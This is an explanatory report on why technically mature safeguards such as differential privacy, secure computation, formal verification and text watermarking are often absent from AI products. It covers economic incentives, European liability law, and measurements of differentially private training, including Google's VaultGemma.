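# Why technically mature safeguards are missing from deployed AI products

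## The safeguards, and what counts as mature and adopted

A safeguard is a technique that developers build into an AI system, or into the computers and files around it, to prevent or limit a harm. Computer scientists have published many such techniques, some of them decades ago and a good number with working code, but AI products often ship without them. OpenAI had a text watermark ready for release by about 2023, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*, but didn't offer one to customers until October 2026. People give several competing explanations for why companies leave safeguards out, and they often mean different things by "mature" and "adopted".

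The four families of technique discussed most often are differential privacy, secure computation, formal verification and watermarking. They have little in common technically, and they often protect people other than those who would pay for them.

### The four techniques

Differential privacy protects the people whose data a company analyses or uses to train a model. A language model can memorise parts of its training text and reproduce them later, and even a table of averages can reveal one person's record to someone who knows enough about the others. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the output of a computation, usually by adding random noise. The strength of the guarantee is measured by a number called epsilon (ε), with smaller values giving stronger protection. The US Census Bureau has used the technique, and so has Google in its reports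 on how people moved around during the Covid pandemic (Amin, Kulesza and Vassilvitskii, 2024, *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy*). Developers need computing time and skilled labour to apply it, and the noise makes the results less accurate for the people who rely on them.

Secure computation covers methods that process data while hiding it from whoever runs the computer. When a hospital sends patient notes to an AI service, the service's staff, or anyone who breaks into its machines, could read them. Homomorphic encryption prevents this by letting the service compute on the data without decrypting it. Multiparty computation lets several organisations, such as banks looking for fraud, compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that is supposed to keep its contents hidden from the machine's operator.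 It usually comes with remote attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that a remote user can use to check which software is running. Secure computation mainly protects the customer who sends the data. The service provider pays first for slower or more specialised machines but can pass the cost on to that customer, which ought to make secure computation the easiest of the four safeguards to sell.

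Formal verification addresses failures that testing misses, since testers can only sample the situations a system will meet. It uses a machine-checked proof that a program or model has a precisely stated property, called the specification, in every case the specification covers. The proof is only as useful as its specification. For example, a proof that a drone's controller never commands too steep a turn does not show that the drone will avoid people. Verification benefits users and bystanders whom a rare failure would harm, but the developer pays for it, mostly for specialists' time, before the product has earned anything.

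Watermarking addresses deception about where a text or image came from. A language model often has several equally good candidates for its next word and chooses between them using a random number. After "The weather today was cold and", for example, it might continue with "overcast" or "grey" (Anthropic, *How Claude’s text watermark works*, 2026). A watermarking system derives that randomness from a secret key and the few preceding words, which creates a statistical pattern that readers cannot see but a detector with the key can find. For images and other files, companies also use Content Credentials, signed metadata under a standard called C2PA that records where a file came from. The metadata holds more detail than a watermark, but a screenshot can destroy it, so OpenAI now puts both in its images (*Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). These safeguards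 protect teachers, editors and readers. The burden falls on the vendor and on customers who would rather nobody knew they had used AI. It can also fall on people who never used the product, when a detector flags text they wrote themselves.

### Three meanings of "mature"

People call a technique mature when researchers agree on what it guarantees and know its limits, or when there is working software that an engineer outside the original research group can install. Product managers have a more demanding standard and call a technique mature only when it works at the scale of a real product, with messy data, impatient users and some people trying to defeat it. Techniques often meet these three standards in a different order.

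The theory of differential privacy came early, but its tools and everyday use have lagged. OpenDP, an open-source library funded by several large institutions, still had no stable release after five years, according to *Why Data Anonymization Has Not Taken Off* (2025), although engineers had other libraries to choose from. Everyday use poses a greater problem. Amin and colleagues at Google Research describe an ordinary analyst who runs dozens of exploratory queries before settling on a question. Each query weakens the privacy guarantee, and a single session can bring the total ε to 50 or more, a level at which they consider the guarantee "all but meaningless".

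Cryptographers have known since 2009 how to run arbitrary calculations on encrypted data, using homomorphic encryption, and free libraries let anyone try it. Running a large AI model this way in a commercial service is harder. *We are not Future-ready* (Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 25 AI developers in Europe. Seven commented on homomorphic encryption, and their views were overwhelmingly negative. One developer thought trusted execution environments were impractical at scale. These are opinions from the summer of 2024. Trusted execution environments also show the opposite gap, because cloud companies already rent them out, but the promise that an operator cannot read the contents rests on the chip maker's engineering rather than a mathematical proof.

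Formal verification has worked for ordinary software. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, the small core of an operating system, behaves as its specification requires. Other researchers have since proved limited properties of neural networks, for example that tiny changes to a particular image will not change the label a network gives it. Nobody has managed to define a harmless chatbot answer precisely enough for a machine to check, so there is no specification of harmlessness to verify a chatbot against.

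OpenAI launched its text watermark, textGrain, before the theory behind it was settled. It announced the watermark on October 5, 2026, and in the same month *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) worked out when detection is possible after people have heavily edited a marked text. The paper proved that in some conditions no detector can find textGrain in its default configuration, though two earlier kinds of watermark would still be detectable. This weakness comes from textGrain's particular construction and is not a necessary result of its aim, which is to preserve some of the model's randomness. The paper presents a toy scheme with the same aim that stays detectable where textGrain does not. OpenAI itself calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations" in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*.

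How mature a technique looks can affect whether people use it. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) objects to the common remark that nobody knows how to choose ε. The paper argues that this remark makes differential privacy look less mature than it is and gives practitioners a justification for avoiding it, while rival methods with much weaker foundations escape the same scrutiny. It would instead require anyone who claims to protect data without differential privacy to justify that claim. The complaint about rival methods is fair, but most of the difficulties that Amin and colleagues describe would remain even if everyone agreed on a value of ε.

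### From paper to product

A technique usually reaches customers in steps. It starts as a research release, meaning a paper or code that outsiders can try but no product uses. A company may then pilot it with a small share of its users, and later may offer it as an optional feature that stays off until a customer turns it on. The last two steps are to make it the default in one region and then everywhere. The move from option to default matters a lot because most people never change a setting.

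Text watermarking offers an example of each step. Google DeepMind published its method, SynthID-Text, in 2024, and Google released a free version for software from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, according to InfoQ (2026). In what amounts to a pilot, Google also served watermarked answers to a portion of its Gemini chatbot's traffic and, according to Anthropic, found no statistically significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI offers textGrain as an option to software developers anywhere who use certain models through its programming interface (API). OpenAI said textGrain would become the default in the European Union within weeks for eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. Anthropic chose a global default for future Claude models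 because it had no durable way to confine the watermark to one region.

Saying that a company has "adopted" a safeguard leaves out who gets it, who can check it and which media it covers. The same OpenAI watermark is optional for some customers, on by default for others and absent for the rest. Only researchers and expert organisations that OpenAI approves can use its detector, so the watermark does little for ordinary readers. OpenAI began putting Content Credentials in images in 2024, added SynthID watermarks to images in May 2026 and to audio in July, and marked text last. Google was already marking most of the text its AI generates before the European rule arrived, according to an Information Age report on Anthropic's announcement.

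A company can truthfully say it uses differential privacy while protecting very little. Its ε may be very large, or its guarantee may cover only part of a person's data, since some systems protect a single record, one day of activity or one browser cookie. Amin and colleagues point out that when the unit is a cookie, someone who often opens private browser sessions is counted as many different people, so those who take the most care over their privacy get the least protection. Privacy technologies can also be in use where customers don't see them. *Privacy Engineering* (2026), a review of the research literature, found adoption concentrated in training pipelines, query systems and analytics platforms, so a product's feature list is poor evidence that it lacks such protection.

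### Six explanations

When a product lacks a technique that is mature in every sense, the simplest explanation is the cost of computing time, engineering work and experts whom few companies employ. *Why Data Anonymization Has Not Taken Off* emphasizes this cost because real datasets, unlike academic examples, need custom solutions. Another explanation is that the technique makes the product's answers slower or less accurate, which users notice and a larger budget may not fix.

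Liability can encourage or discourage safeguards. If the law leaves outsiders to bear the losses from a harm, a company saves nothing by preventing it. A safeguard can also create legal exposure, as when a detector wrongly flags a student for cheating. The customer demand explanation covers both buyers who will not pay extra for a safeguard and buyers who would leave because of one. The organisational explanation is that the team that would have to build the safeguard may get no credit for preventing harm, or that nobody may have the authority to settle a dispute about it.

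People who believe in a technique tend to overlook a sixth possibility, that it does not solve the product's problem. A teacher wants to know whether a student wrote an essay. Claude's watermark can show that Claude was probably involved at some point, but by Anthropic's own account it cannot separate an essay that Claude wrote from one that Claude heavily edited. Amin and colleagues raise a deeper objection of this kind to differential privacy. It was meant to replace messy judgements about privacy with a number, yet an analyst must first decide how large a contribution to allow from any one person. A tight cap cuts off the unusual cases, which may be the interesting ones, while a loose cap requires far more noise than a typical person's protection needs. If the analyst picks the cap by looking at the data, the formal guarantee no longer holds. The company must also keep identifiers that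 link every record to a person, which it could otherwise have deleted. A product team that decides against a safeguard after considering such problems may not be careless or trying to save money.

More than one explanation can fit a single case. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, called watermarking "both ineffective and a competitive disadvantage", arguing that a determined cheat can move to a vendor that does not mark its text. His first objection falls under poor fit and his second under customer demand. A company that accepted both could not easily say which one had led it to leave watermarking out.

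### What different kinds of evidence can show

Economic and legal theory can identify who has a reason to pay for a safeguard, but it cannot show that anyone at a company reasoned that way. Technical measurements are most useful for ruling out explanations. Anthropic reports that its watermark needs no extra tokens (the word fragments that a model produces and customers pay for), has a negligible effect on speed and made no difference to quality in internal tests. If so, running costs and lost performance are unlikely to have kept watermarks out of earlier Claude models, though the work of building and supporting a detector might have. Measurements are limited by what researchers choose to measure. According to *Privacy Engineering*, evaluations most often report how much usefulness a technique sacrifices for privacy, and less consistently report how well it resists attack, which a product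 team facing real attackers may need to know.

An audit of a finished product can establish whether a safeguard is present, but not why the developer included or omitted it. Auditors also miss safeguards that leave no outward trace. They can check an image for Content Credentials, but they can rarely determine from a model's answers whether its developer trained it with differential privacy.

Interviews do show what motives people report. Klymenko and colleagues interviewed 25 people, 17 of them recruited from more than 150 approached on LinkedIn and eight found through personal contacts and referrals. Everyone received the questions in advance, and the researchers warn that participants may have given answers that would make them look good. All 25 had technical jobs, so they can describe engineering obstacles more reliably than the decisions of a legal department or a board. Even so, an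 engineer who says nobody knows how to set ε may be describing a real obstacle or repeating an excuse.

Customer surveys have a similar weakness, because people can threaten to leave without having to follow through. In one survey that Willison cites, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users told OpenAI that they would use it less if it deployed watermarks and a rival did not. Nobody knows how many would have done so. Records of what people buy or switch off are a better guide, where they exist. Company decisions also carry more weight than survey answers because money is at stake, but the reasons given for them are only those the company was willing to publish.

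A law that makes a safeguard compulsory comes closest to an experiment. The European Union's AI Act has required providers to make generated text detectable since August 2, 2026, and both Anthropic and OpenAI named the Act when they announced their watermarks. This is good evidence that large vendors were able to mark text, but weaker evidence about why they had waited. The Act gave companies a legal reason to act and also eased the worry about marking text while competitors did not, so explanations based on liability and on customer demand would both predict what happened.

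## What economics and liability law predict

Explanations based on liability and on customer demand are easier to keep apart when each has its own term in an inequality. A company that cares only about profit should adopt a safeguard when

G + R > C + D

G is the profit on extra sales that the safeguard attracts, and R is the drop in what the company expects to pay for harm. C is the cost of building and running the safeguard. D is the profit the company loses when customers leave because the product has become slower, less accurate or less welcome. The avoided liability, R, has parts of its own:

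R = s × (p₀ − p₁) × H

H is the size of the harm, p₀ and p₁ are its yearly probabilities without and with the safeguard, and s is the share of the harm the company ends up paying for.

Most of the explanations for missing safeguards correspond to one of these terms. Expensive engineering raises C, lost performance raises D, indifferent customers keep G near zero, and weak liability law keeps s low. If a technique does not fit the product's problem, p₁ stays close to p₀. Only the organisational explanation has no corresponding term, because the inequality treats the company as one person who knows all the figures.

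### A worked example

Suppose a company sells clinics an AI service that summarises patient notes, and is considering whether to run it inside trusted execution environments. Using invented numbers, a leak would cause €40 million of harm, and the safeguard would cut the yearly probability of a leak from 10% to 2%, so it would prevent €3.2 million of expected harm a year.

| Invented figures, € million a year | Company pays for all the harm | Company pays for a quarter |
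|---|---|---|
| Profit on extra sales (G) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Avoided liability (R) | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Total gain | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Running cost (C) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Profit on lost sales (D) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total cost | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Profitable choice | Adopt | Leave out |

In both columns, the same safeguard costs €2.5 million and prevents €3.2 million of harm, but in the second column most of the benefit goes to patients, who are not party to the sale. With these figures, the company adopts the safeguard only if it expects to pay for at least 66% of the harm.

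Several things can push the share below that. Victims may never learn where a leak came from, or the law may not recognise their loss. A start-up worth €5 million cannot pay for €40 million of harm, whatever a court orders. Real companies also have little idea of p₀, especially for kinds of accidents they have not yet had.

### Harm to outsiders

Economists call the harm that falls on the patients an externality. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) argued that incentives of this kind explain insecure computer systems at least as well as technical difficulty does. His first example was cash machine fraud. When a customer in the United States disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless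 and eventually suffered widespread fraud. American banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security.

Surprisingly, American banks spent less. Liability seems to have made them choose their precautions better, rather than simply buy more of them. This evidence is only suggestive, because the comparison covers just four countries, which also differed in other ways.

Anderson also repeats the economist Hal Varian's example that people might happily spend $100 on anti-virus software to protect their own computers, but would hardly spend $1 to stop those computers being used to attack Amazon or Microsoft. A hospital that buys secure computation is making something like the $100 purchase, since it protects its own patients and reputation. A student who pays for a watermarked chatbot gets no benefit from the watermark and may be caught because of it. Differential privacy looks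 like the $1 purchase when the training data came from strangers, and more like the $100 one when a client's own records train the model. Formal verification could be either, depending on whether a failure would injure the user or a passer-by. If externalities matter most, secure computation should reach paying customers well before text watermarks do, unless lawmakers intervene.

The same paper explains why companies often ship first and add security later. Software tends to become more useful as more people use it, and switching is hard, so an early leader may keep the whole market. Anderson calls shipping early and fixing later "perfectly rational behaviour" in such markets. A company that delays a launch to add a safeguard therefore risks losing the market to a rival, on top of paying the engineers. This reasoning applies only partly to chatbots, because many users can move to a rival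 in minutes. But that also makes it riskier to add any safeguard that users dislike.

### Buyers who cannot tell the difference

Even customers who would pay for protection may be unable to tell which vendor supplies it. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) analyzes the consequences of this problem in the used-car market, where sellers know the quality of each car and buyers know only the average.

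In his model, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car of quality x at x, and a buyer values it at 1.5x. At any price p up to 2, only the owners of cars worth p or less to them will sell, so the average car on offer has quality p/2. A buyer values that car at 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, which is less than the price. Above 2, every owner will sell, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer. Nobody trades at any price, even though buyers value every car more than its owner does.

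Two AI vendors might both promise to protect customers' data, though one trains its model with differential privacy and a small ε and the other has only a well-written privacy policy. Customers would see much the same promise on both websites and pay the same price, so the careful vendor would bear the cost and gain no sales. The market as a whole is unlikely to collapse as it does in Akerlof's model, because customers can judge speed and accuracy by using the product, but vendors have reason to economise on the qualities that customers can't see.

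Akerlof's remedies include brand names, licensing and guarantees, which move the risk to the seller. Independent evaluation is another remedy, but Anderson had seen it go wrong. Under the American Orange Book scheme, the government evaluated the security of products that it would itself rely on. Under the later Common Criteria, the vendor chose and paid the evaluator, so it had an incentive to choose the most lenient one. An AI developer that hires its own auditor has the same incentive.

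The lemons problem eases when a seller can prove quality cheaply. Lecture notes from MIT pair the lemons principle with a "full disclosure principle" that is roughly its inverse. The best seller offers proof, the next best must do the same or look worse than it is, and eventually buyers assume the worst of anyone who stays silent. Remote attestation gives vendors of secure computation something close to such proof. When a vendor advertises an ε for differential privacy, customers have not seen the training run it describes, so the lemons problem should be more severe there.

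### Waiting for a rival

Some safeguards are worth little until other companies adopt them. Content Credentials on a photograph help readers only if editing software preserves them and websites display them. Anderson notes that credit cards took almost two decades to take off because shops and cardholders each waited for the other. Text watermarks have the further problem that some customers would pay to avoid them.

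The table below gives invented changes in yearly profit, in millions of euros, for two firms that sell similar chatbots. The changes are measured from the case where neither firm marks its text.

| | Firm B marks its text | Firm B waits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A marks its text | A gains 1, B gains 1 | A loses 4, B gains 3 |
| Firm A waits | A gains 3, B loses 4 | A gains 0, B gains 0 |

If B marks its text, A earns 3 by waiting and only 1 by marking. If B waits, A earns nothing by waiting and loses 4 by marking. A therefore does better by waiting in either case, and so does B. Both then earn nothing, though each would earn 1 if both marked their text. A penalty of 5 for unmarked text would make marking the better choice for each firm, whatever the other did. The fines behind the European rule also make waiting less attractive.

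A small change to the figures leads to a different policy. Suppose a firm that waited while its rival marked its text gained only 0.5, because few customers switched. Each firm would then mark its text if it were confident the other would too, and an industry agreement with a common starting date might be enough. It isn't clear which version is closer to the truth. Google was marking most of its generated text before the European rule arrived, so going first can't have been ruinous for every firm. Neither version includes open models, which people can run without a watermark.

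### Negligence and the slow industry

Courts can hold a company liable for carelessness, which raises the share of harm it pays for. The best-known American test for carelessness comes from a case about a barge, the *Anna C*, which broke loose in New York Harbor in January 1944 after men from a tug had adjusted its lines. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull, and sank with a cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak because the man in charge had gone ashore twenty-one hours before it broke loose.

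In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is liable if the burden of adequate precautions (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) times the gravity of the injury (L). In the clinic example, the burden is €2.5 million and the safeguard prevents €3.2 million of expected harm, so a court using the formula would find the company negligent for omitting it. The company would then owe patients for their losses, and adopting the safeguard would become the profitable choice. Economists like the formula because it gives a company a reason to treat outsiders' losses as its own.

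The Second Circuit's decision was narrower. Hand applied the formula to the barge's owner, whose carelessness reduced its compensation for the sinking by a third. He held only that the bargee should have been aboard during daylight working hours unless he had an excuse. He left open whether a bargee had to stay aboard at night, and accepted that custom might settle that question.

An AI company would be quick to argue that hardly anyone in the industry uses the safeguard. Hand (1932) had rejected that defence of custom fifteen years earlier, in *The T.J. Hooper*. In March 1928 two tugs towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast passed a sheltered anchorage in fair weather, and each lost a barge in the gale that followed. A weather station was broadcasting forecasts twice a day, but the tugs' owner had not supplied radios and the masters' own sets did not work. Four other tows had taken shelter,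 and one of the two masters admitted that he would have done so too if he had heard the evening forecast.

Suitable radios were cheap and reasonably reliable, but only one company on the coast provided them. Judge Hand still held the tugs liable, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. He added that some precautions are so imperative that even universal neglect is no excuse. He did not need to go that far to decide the case, because some tugs had radios and others did not, so there was no settled custom to overrule.

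Lawyers had applied the argument to data security by 2001, when *Implementing HIPAA*, a law firm's guide to American rules on health records, cited Hand for the idea that available technology raises the standard of care. The argument also gives early adopters some influence over their rivals' legal position, because once one large vendor marks text by default, the others can no longer argue that nobody does it.

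The facts carry over less easily to AI. The radio was cheap, and a captain admitted that it would have prevented the loss. The closest AI safeguard is a trusted execution environment, which companies can already rent. If an employee of the service reads patients' notes, the patients can say exactly what the safeguard would have stopped. Someone defrauded by an AI-written letter would have a harder case, because they would need to show that somebody would have run a detector and acted on the result, and that the fraudster would not have used another model instead. A person whose details leaked from a model would have to show that the model had memorised them and that training with a particular ε would have prevented this. With formal verification, the dispute would be over whether any reasonable specification would have covered the accident.

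A court can also value coal and flour at their market prices, but it can only guess at the cost of an exposed diagnosis. And a company can use its contracts to avoid liability for losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes them.

### Europe's new product rules

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a manufacturer must pay for damage from a defective product even if it was not at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* set that date, which is a day earlier than the original text said. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which also doesn't require proof of fault.

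The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front, mention AI systems and include software that customers use through the cloud, but they exclude information, such as the contents of an e-book. A court would therefore have to decide whether a chatbot's dangerous answer is a fault in the software or mere content. The directive also exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity.

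Several of the directive's provisions should increase the share of harm that manufacturers pay for. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume one unless the company rebuts it. Claimants do not have to explain how an AI system works. A company cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person, so terms like JPMorgan's would fail for any damage that the directive covers.

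However, the directive covers only death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, unless people use it exclusively for work; and the destruction or corruption of data that people do not use professionally. Leaking data does not count as destroying it, and according to the recitals, privacy infringements, discrimination and purely financial losses do not trigger liability by themselves. ActuIA notes that, as a result, companies that sell AI agents under their own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for lost money. The directive therefore gives drone makers a stronger reason to verify their controllers, but gives hardly anyone a reason to adopt differential privacy, secure computation or watermarks. People whose data leaks still have claims under data protection law, which the directive does not change.

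Evidence about a company's rivals also helps European claimants less than it helped the barge owner in 1932. A court may consider the existence of a better product, but that alone does not make another one defective. Manufacturers have a state-of-the-art defence, under which they escape liability if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The defence does not depend on whether companies usually fixed the defect or could afford to. Researchers have published so much on how models memorise data, for example, that a developer could hardly call the problem undiscoverable. Member states may keep existing rules that remove the defence, and may add new ones for particular categories of product.

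The European Commission also proposed, then withdrew, a separate AI Liability Directive that would have helped claimants prove fault under national law, including for some harms that the product rules leave out. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left. By late October 2026, lawmakers were divided over whether to bring such rules back, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. The gap concerns leaks, discrimination and lost money. Product liability already covers the example one Green member gave: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative."

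### Rulings on memorised text

Copyright holders have had more success in court than most people whose data ends up in a model. In November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany. The court treated song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised and could reproduce as copies under copyright law. The first-instance judgment was open to appeal. If higher courts agree, memorisation becomes expensive for developers when the text belongs to an organisation with lawyers and many works to protect. An individual whose old forum posts a model can reproduce is much less likely to sue.

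The Munich court faulted OpenAI for copying, not for training its models without differential privacy. A developer could respond by buying a licence or filtering the model's output, either of which might be easier than retraining. This kind of liability makes the harm more expensive for the company but lets it choose the remedy.

GEMA's case therefore does not establish that leaving out one of the four techniques is itself a legal fault, and neither do the tug and barge cases. No court could have applied the new directive to an AI product by early December 2026. A court may have found such a fault in other litigation, perhaps over a data breach.

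### When a safeguard becomes a promise

A cautious lawyer might advise against a safeguard altogether, because a company that advertises a particular ε for differential privacy, or tells customers that nobody can read their data, makes a promise that a future claimant could try to prove false. A company that says nothing about the safeguard avoids that risk. The expected cost of a broken promise therefore has to be added to the cost side of the inequality. In the clinic example, a further €1.5 million of expected liability would raise the company's costs to €4 million, more than the €3.6 million gain, so it would leave the safeguard out even if it pays for all the harm.

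The European Union directive gives this worry some basis. Courts must consider how a company presents its product and, if the product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, whether it failed to do so. The recitals give the example of a smoke alarm. After an accident, a company that sells a safety monitor for industrial robots would have to answer for whether the product failed to prevent damage, while a company that sells only the robot would not.

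Companies can limit the risk by promising less, and OpenAI may be frank about the limits of text watermarking partly for this reason. But customers pay less for weaker promises, and under the recitals a company cannot make a defective product safe by listing everything that might go wrong.

A safeguard can also move liability away from the company that adopts it. Anderson cites digital signature laws, which moved the risk of forgery from the bank that relied on the signature to the person who had supposedly signed. An AI vendor with signed records of what its machines were running might use them to argue that a leak began with the customer. That would make the safeguard more attractive to the vendor and less attractive to the customer.

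The lawyer's advice makes most sense where leaving out a safeguard carries little legal risk, as is the case for now with privacy and provenance under European product law. A drone maker gains much less by keeping quiet, because it is liable if a defect in the drone injures someone, whether or not it promised anything.

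## Measurements of differential privacy: what training with it costs

How much reason a developer has to stop a model leaking personal data depends partly on how well the protection works and what drawbacks it has. Leaks usually start with memorisation. Training adjusts a language model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts text better, and in the process the model stores some passages almost word for word. Someone who types the beginning of such a passage may get the rest.

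In *Five things privacy experts know about AI* (2025), the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines writes that developers can't predict which passages a model will memorise, and that larger models memorise more. Removing names, deleting duplicate documents and filtering answers make leaks less likely, but a clever attacker can get around these measures. Desfontaines considers differential privacy the only robust way to prevent memorisation.

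### What the guarantee means

Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, worked out a practical way to train neural networks under this definition:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is a randomized procedure, in this case the whole training run. D and D′ are two datasets that differ in a single entry. S is any set of possible results, such as all the models that would complete a certain sentence with a certain phone number, and Pr[M(D) ∈ S] is the probability that training on D produces one of them. The number e is about 2.718, so e^ε is the largest factor by which one entry can change that probability. The last term, δ, is a small allowance for cases where the change exceeds that factor. It should be smaller than one divided by the number of entries, because otherwise a program that published one randomly chosen entry in full could satisfy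 the inequality. The inequality must hold for every S and every such pair of datasets, in either order.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 1% chance that a particular person is in the training data, or odds of 1 to 99. If ε is 2 and δ is negligible, studying the trained model can multiply those odds by at most e², or about 7.39. That raises them to at most 7.39 to 99, a probability of about 6.9%. The maximum multiplier grows exponentially with ε.

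| ε | Largest change in the odds | Highest possible suspicion, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 6.9% |
| 5 | 148 times | 60% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 97% |
| 16 | 8.9 million times | 99.999% |

These are upper limits, and most observers would learn much less. The limits hold even for an observer who already knows every other entry in the dataset. They rise with each release, so two releases that each satisfy an ε of 2 together satisfy an ε of 4, as Desfontaines shows in *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*.

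The guarantee covers only the risk added by including a person's data. If a model learns from medical records that smoking causes cancer, an insurer could use this against a smoker whose records the developer never had, and that would not count as a leak under differential privacy. Cummings and Sarathy (2024), in *Centering Policy and Practice*, point out that people often care about the absolute risk that someone will guess their secret by any means. They add that many organisations consider protection against a nearly all-knowing observer stronger than they need, and that it reduces accuracy.

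### Private training, step by step

Private training changes almost every part of the ordinary training process. In ordinary training, a program takes a batch of examples and computes the gradient, which is the direction and size of the parameter change that would most reduce the model's errors on them. It then moves the parameters slightly in that direction and repeats with another batch.

Differentially private training computes a separate gradient for each example so that it can limit how much each one contributes, whereas ordinary training needs only the batch's average. A gradient contains one number for every parameter, so in a billion-parameter model each example adds a billion numbers, and the chips run out of memory sooner.

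The next step is clipping, in which the program shrinks any gradient longer than a chosen limit, C, to that length. When C is 1, a gradient of length 5 loses four fifths of its influence, while one of length 0.5 is unaffected. Long gradients tend to come from examples the model predicts poorly, such as rare names and unusual facts, so clipping pushes the model towards what is common.

The program then sums the clipped gradients and adds random noise to the total for every parameter. The noise has a standard deviation of σ × C, where σ is a multiplier that the developer chooses. Dividing by the batch size, B, gives an average in which the noise has a standard deviation of σ × C / B. If σ and C are both 1, that is 0.001 for a batch of 1,000 examples and 0.00001 for a batch of 100,000. The useful part of the average stays about the same size, so the noise distorts it less in a large batch. But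 the larger batch takes 100 times as much computing per step. It also uses each example more often, which increases the privacy loss faster, so the benefit eventually levels off.

Each training step reveals a little more about the data, and the program keeps a running total. Abadi and colleagues invented a more precise way to calculate it. In their example of 10,000 steps, each using 1% of the data, the best earlier method gave an ε of about 9.34, while theirs gave about 1.26. The training and the noise were identical, so an ε can be large partly because the method overestimates the privacy loss. Training has to stop when the total reaches the developer's limit, even if the model is still improving.

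For *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 levels of noise, and used the results to predict the best way to use a given amount of computing. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model would have about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion for one trained without differential privacy.

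They also found that more computing eventually hardly helps. With data from 100 million people and an ε of 1, progress levelled off at about 10²⁰ operations and a model of 114 million parameters. To improve the model further, the developer needs data from more people or a weaker privacy guarantee. Even a company that can pay for slower training cannot recover all the lost accuracy by spending more on computing. These experiments used BERT, an older kind of model that fills in missing words, so the exact figures may not carry over to chatbots.

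### VaultGemma

Google used this research to plan VaultGemma, which it released in September 2025. Sinha and McKenna (2025) described it in *VaultGemma* as the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. It has 1 billion parameters, and its privacy guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words.

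The technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a training set of 13 trillion tokens, mostly English web pages, code and science articles. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips, with about 518,000 sequences in each batch. The chips processed about 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats, or roughly 53,000 per parameter. A common rule for ordinary training is 20 tokens per parameter, though developers often exceed it for small models. Google also kept the sequences short to save computing, so VaultGemma can take in only 1,024 tokens at once, too few for a long document.

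The report compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and with OpenAI's GPT-2, which dates from 2019.

| Benchmark, score in % | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
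| TriviaQA (trivia) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |

VaultGemma scores lower than Gemma 3 on every test, especially on trivia. Its ARC-Challenge score is close to guessing, since most of the questions offer four answers. Google estimates that private training now yields models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. That may be slightly generous, because VaultGemma beats GPT-2 on only three of the six tests they share and loses on the other three. But GPT-2's ARC-Challenge score looks suspiciously high, because it exceeds even Gemma 3's. Differential privacy also doesn't explain the whole difference between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma uses the design and data of the older Gemma 2.

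The privacy results were much better. Google took about a million samples of the training data, gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of each and checked whether it produced the next 50. It never did, even when Google allowed up to 10% of the text to differ. All the ordinary Gemma models had memorised a detectable amount of their training data.

However, the ordinary models memorised less with each generation, because Google changed their design and training in other ways. Differential privacy is worth its drawbacks only if it prevents enough memorisation beyond what those less burdensome changes prevent, and that additional amount has been shrinking.

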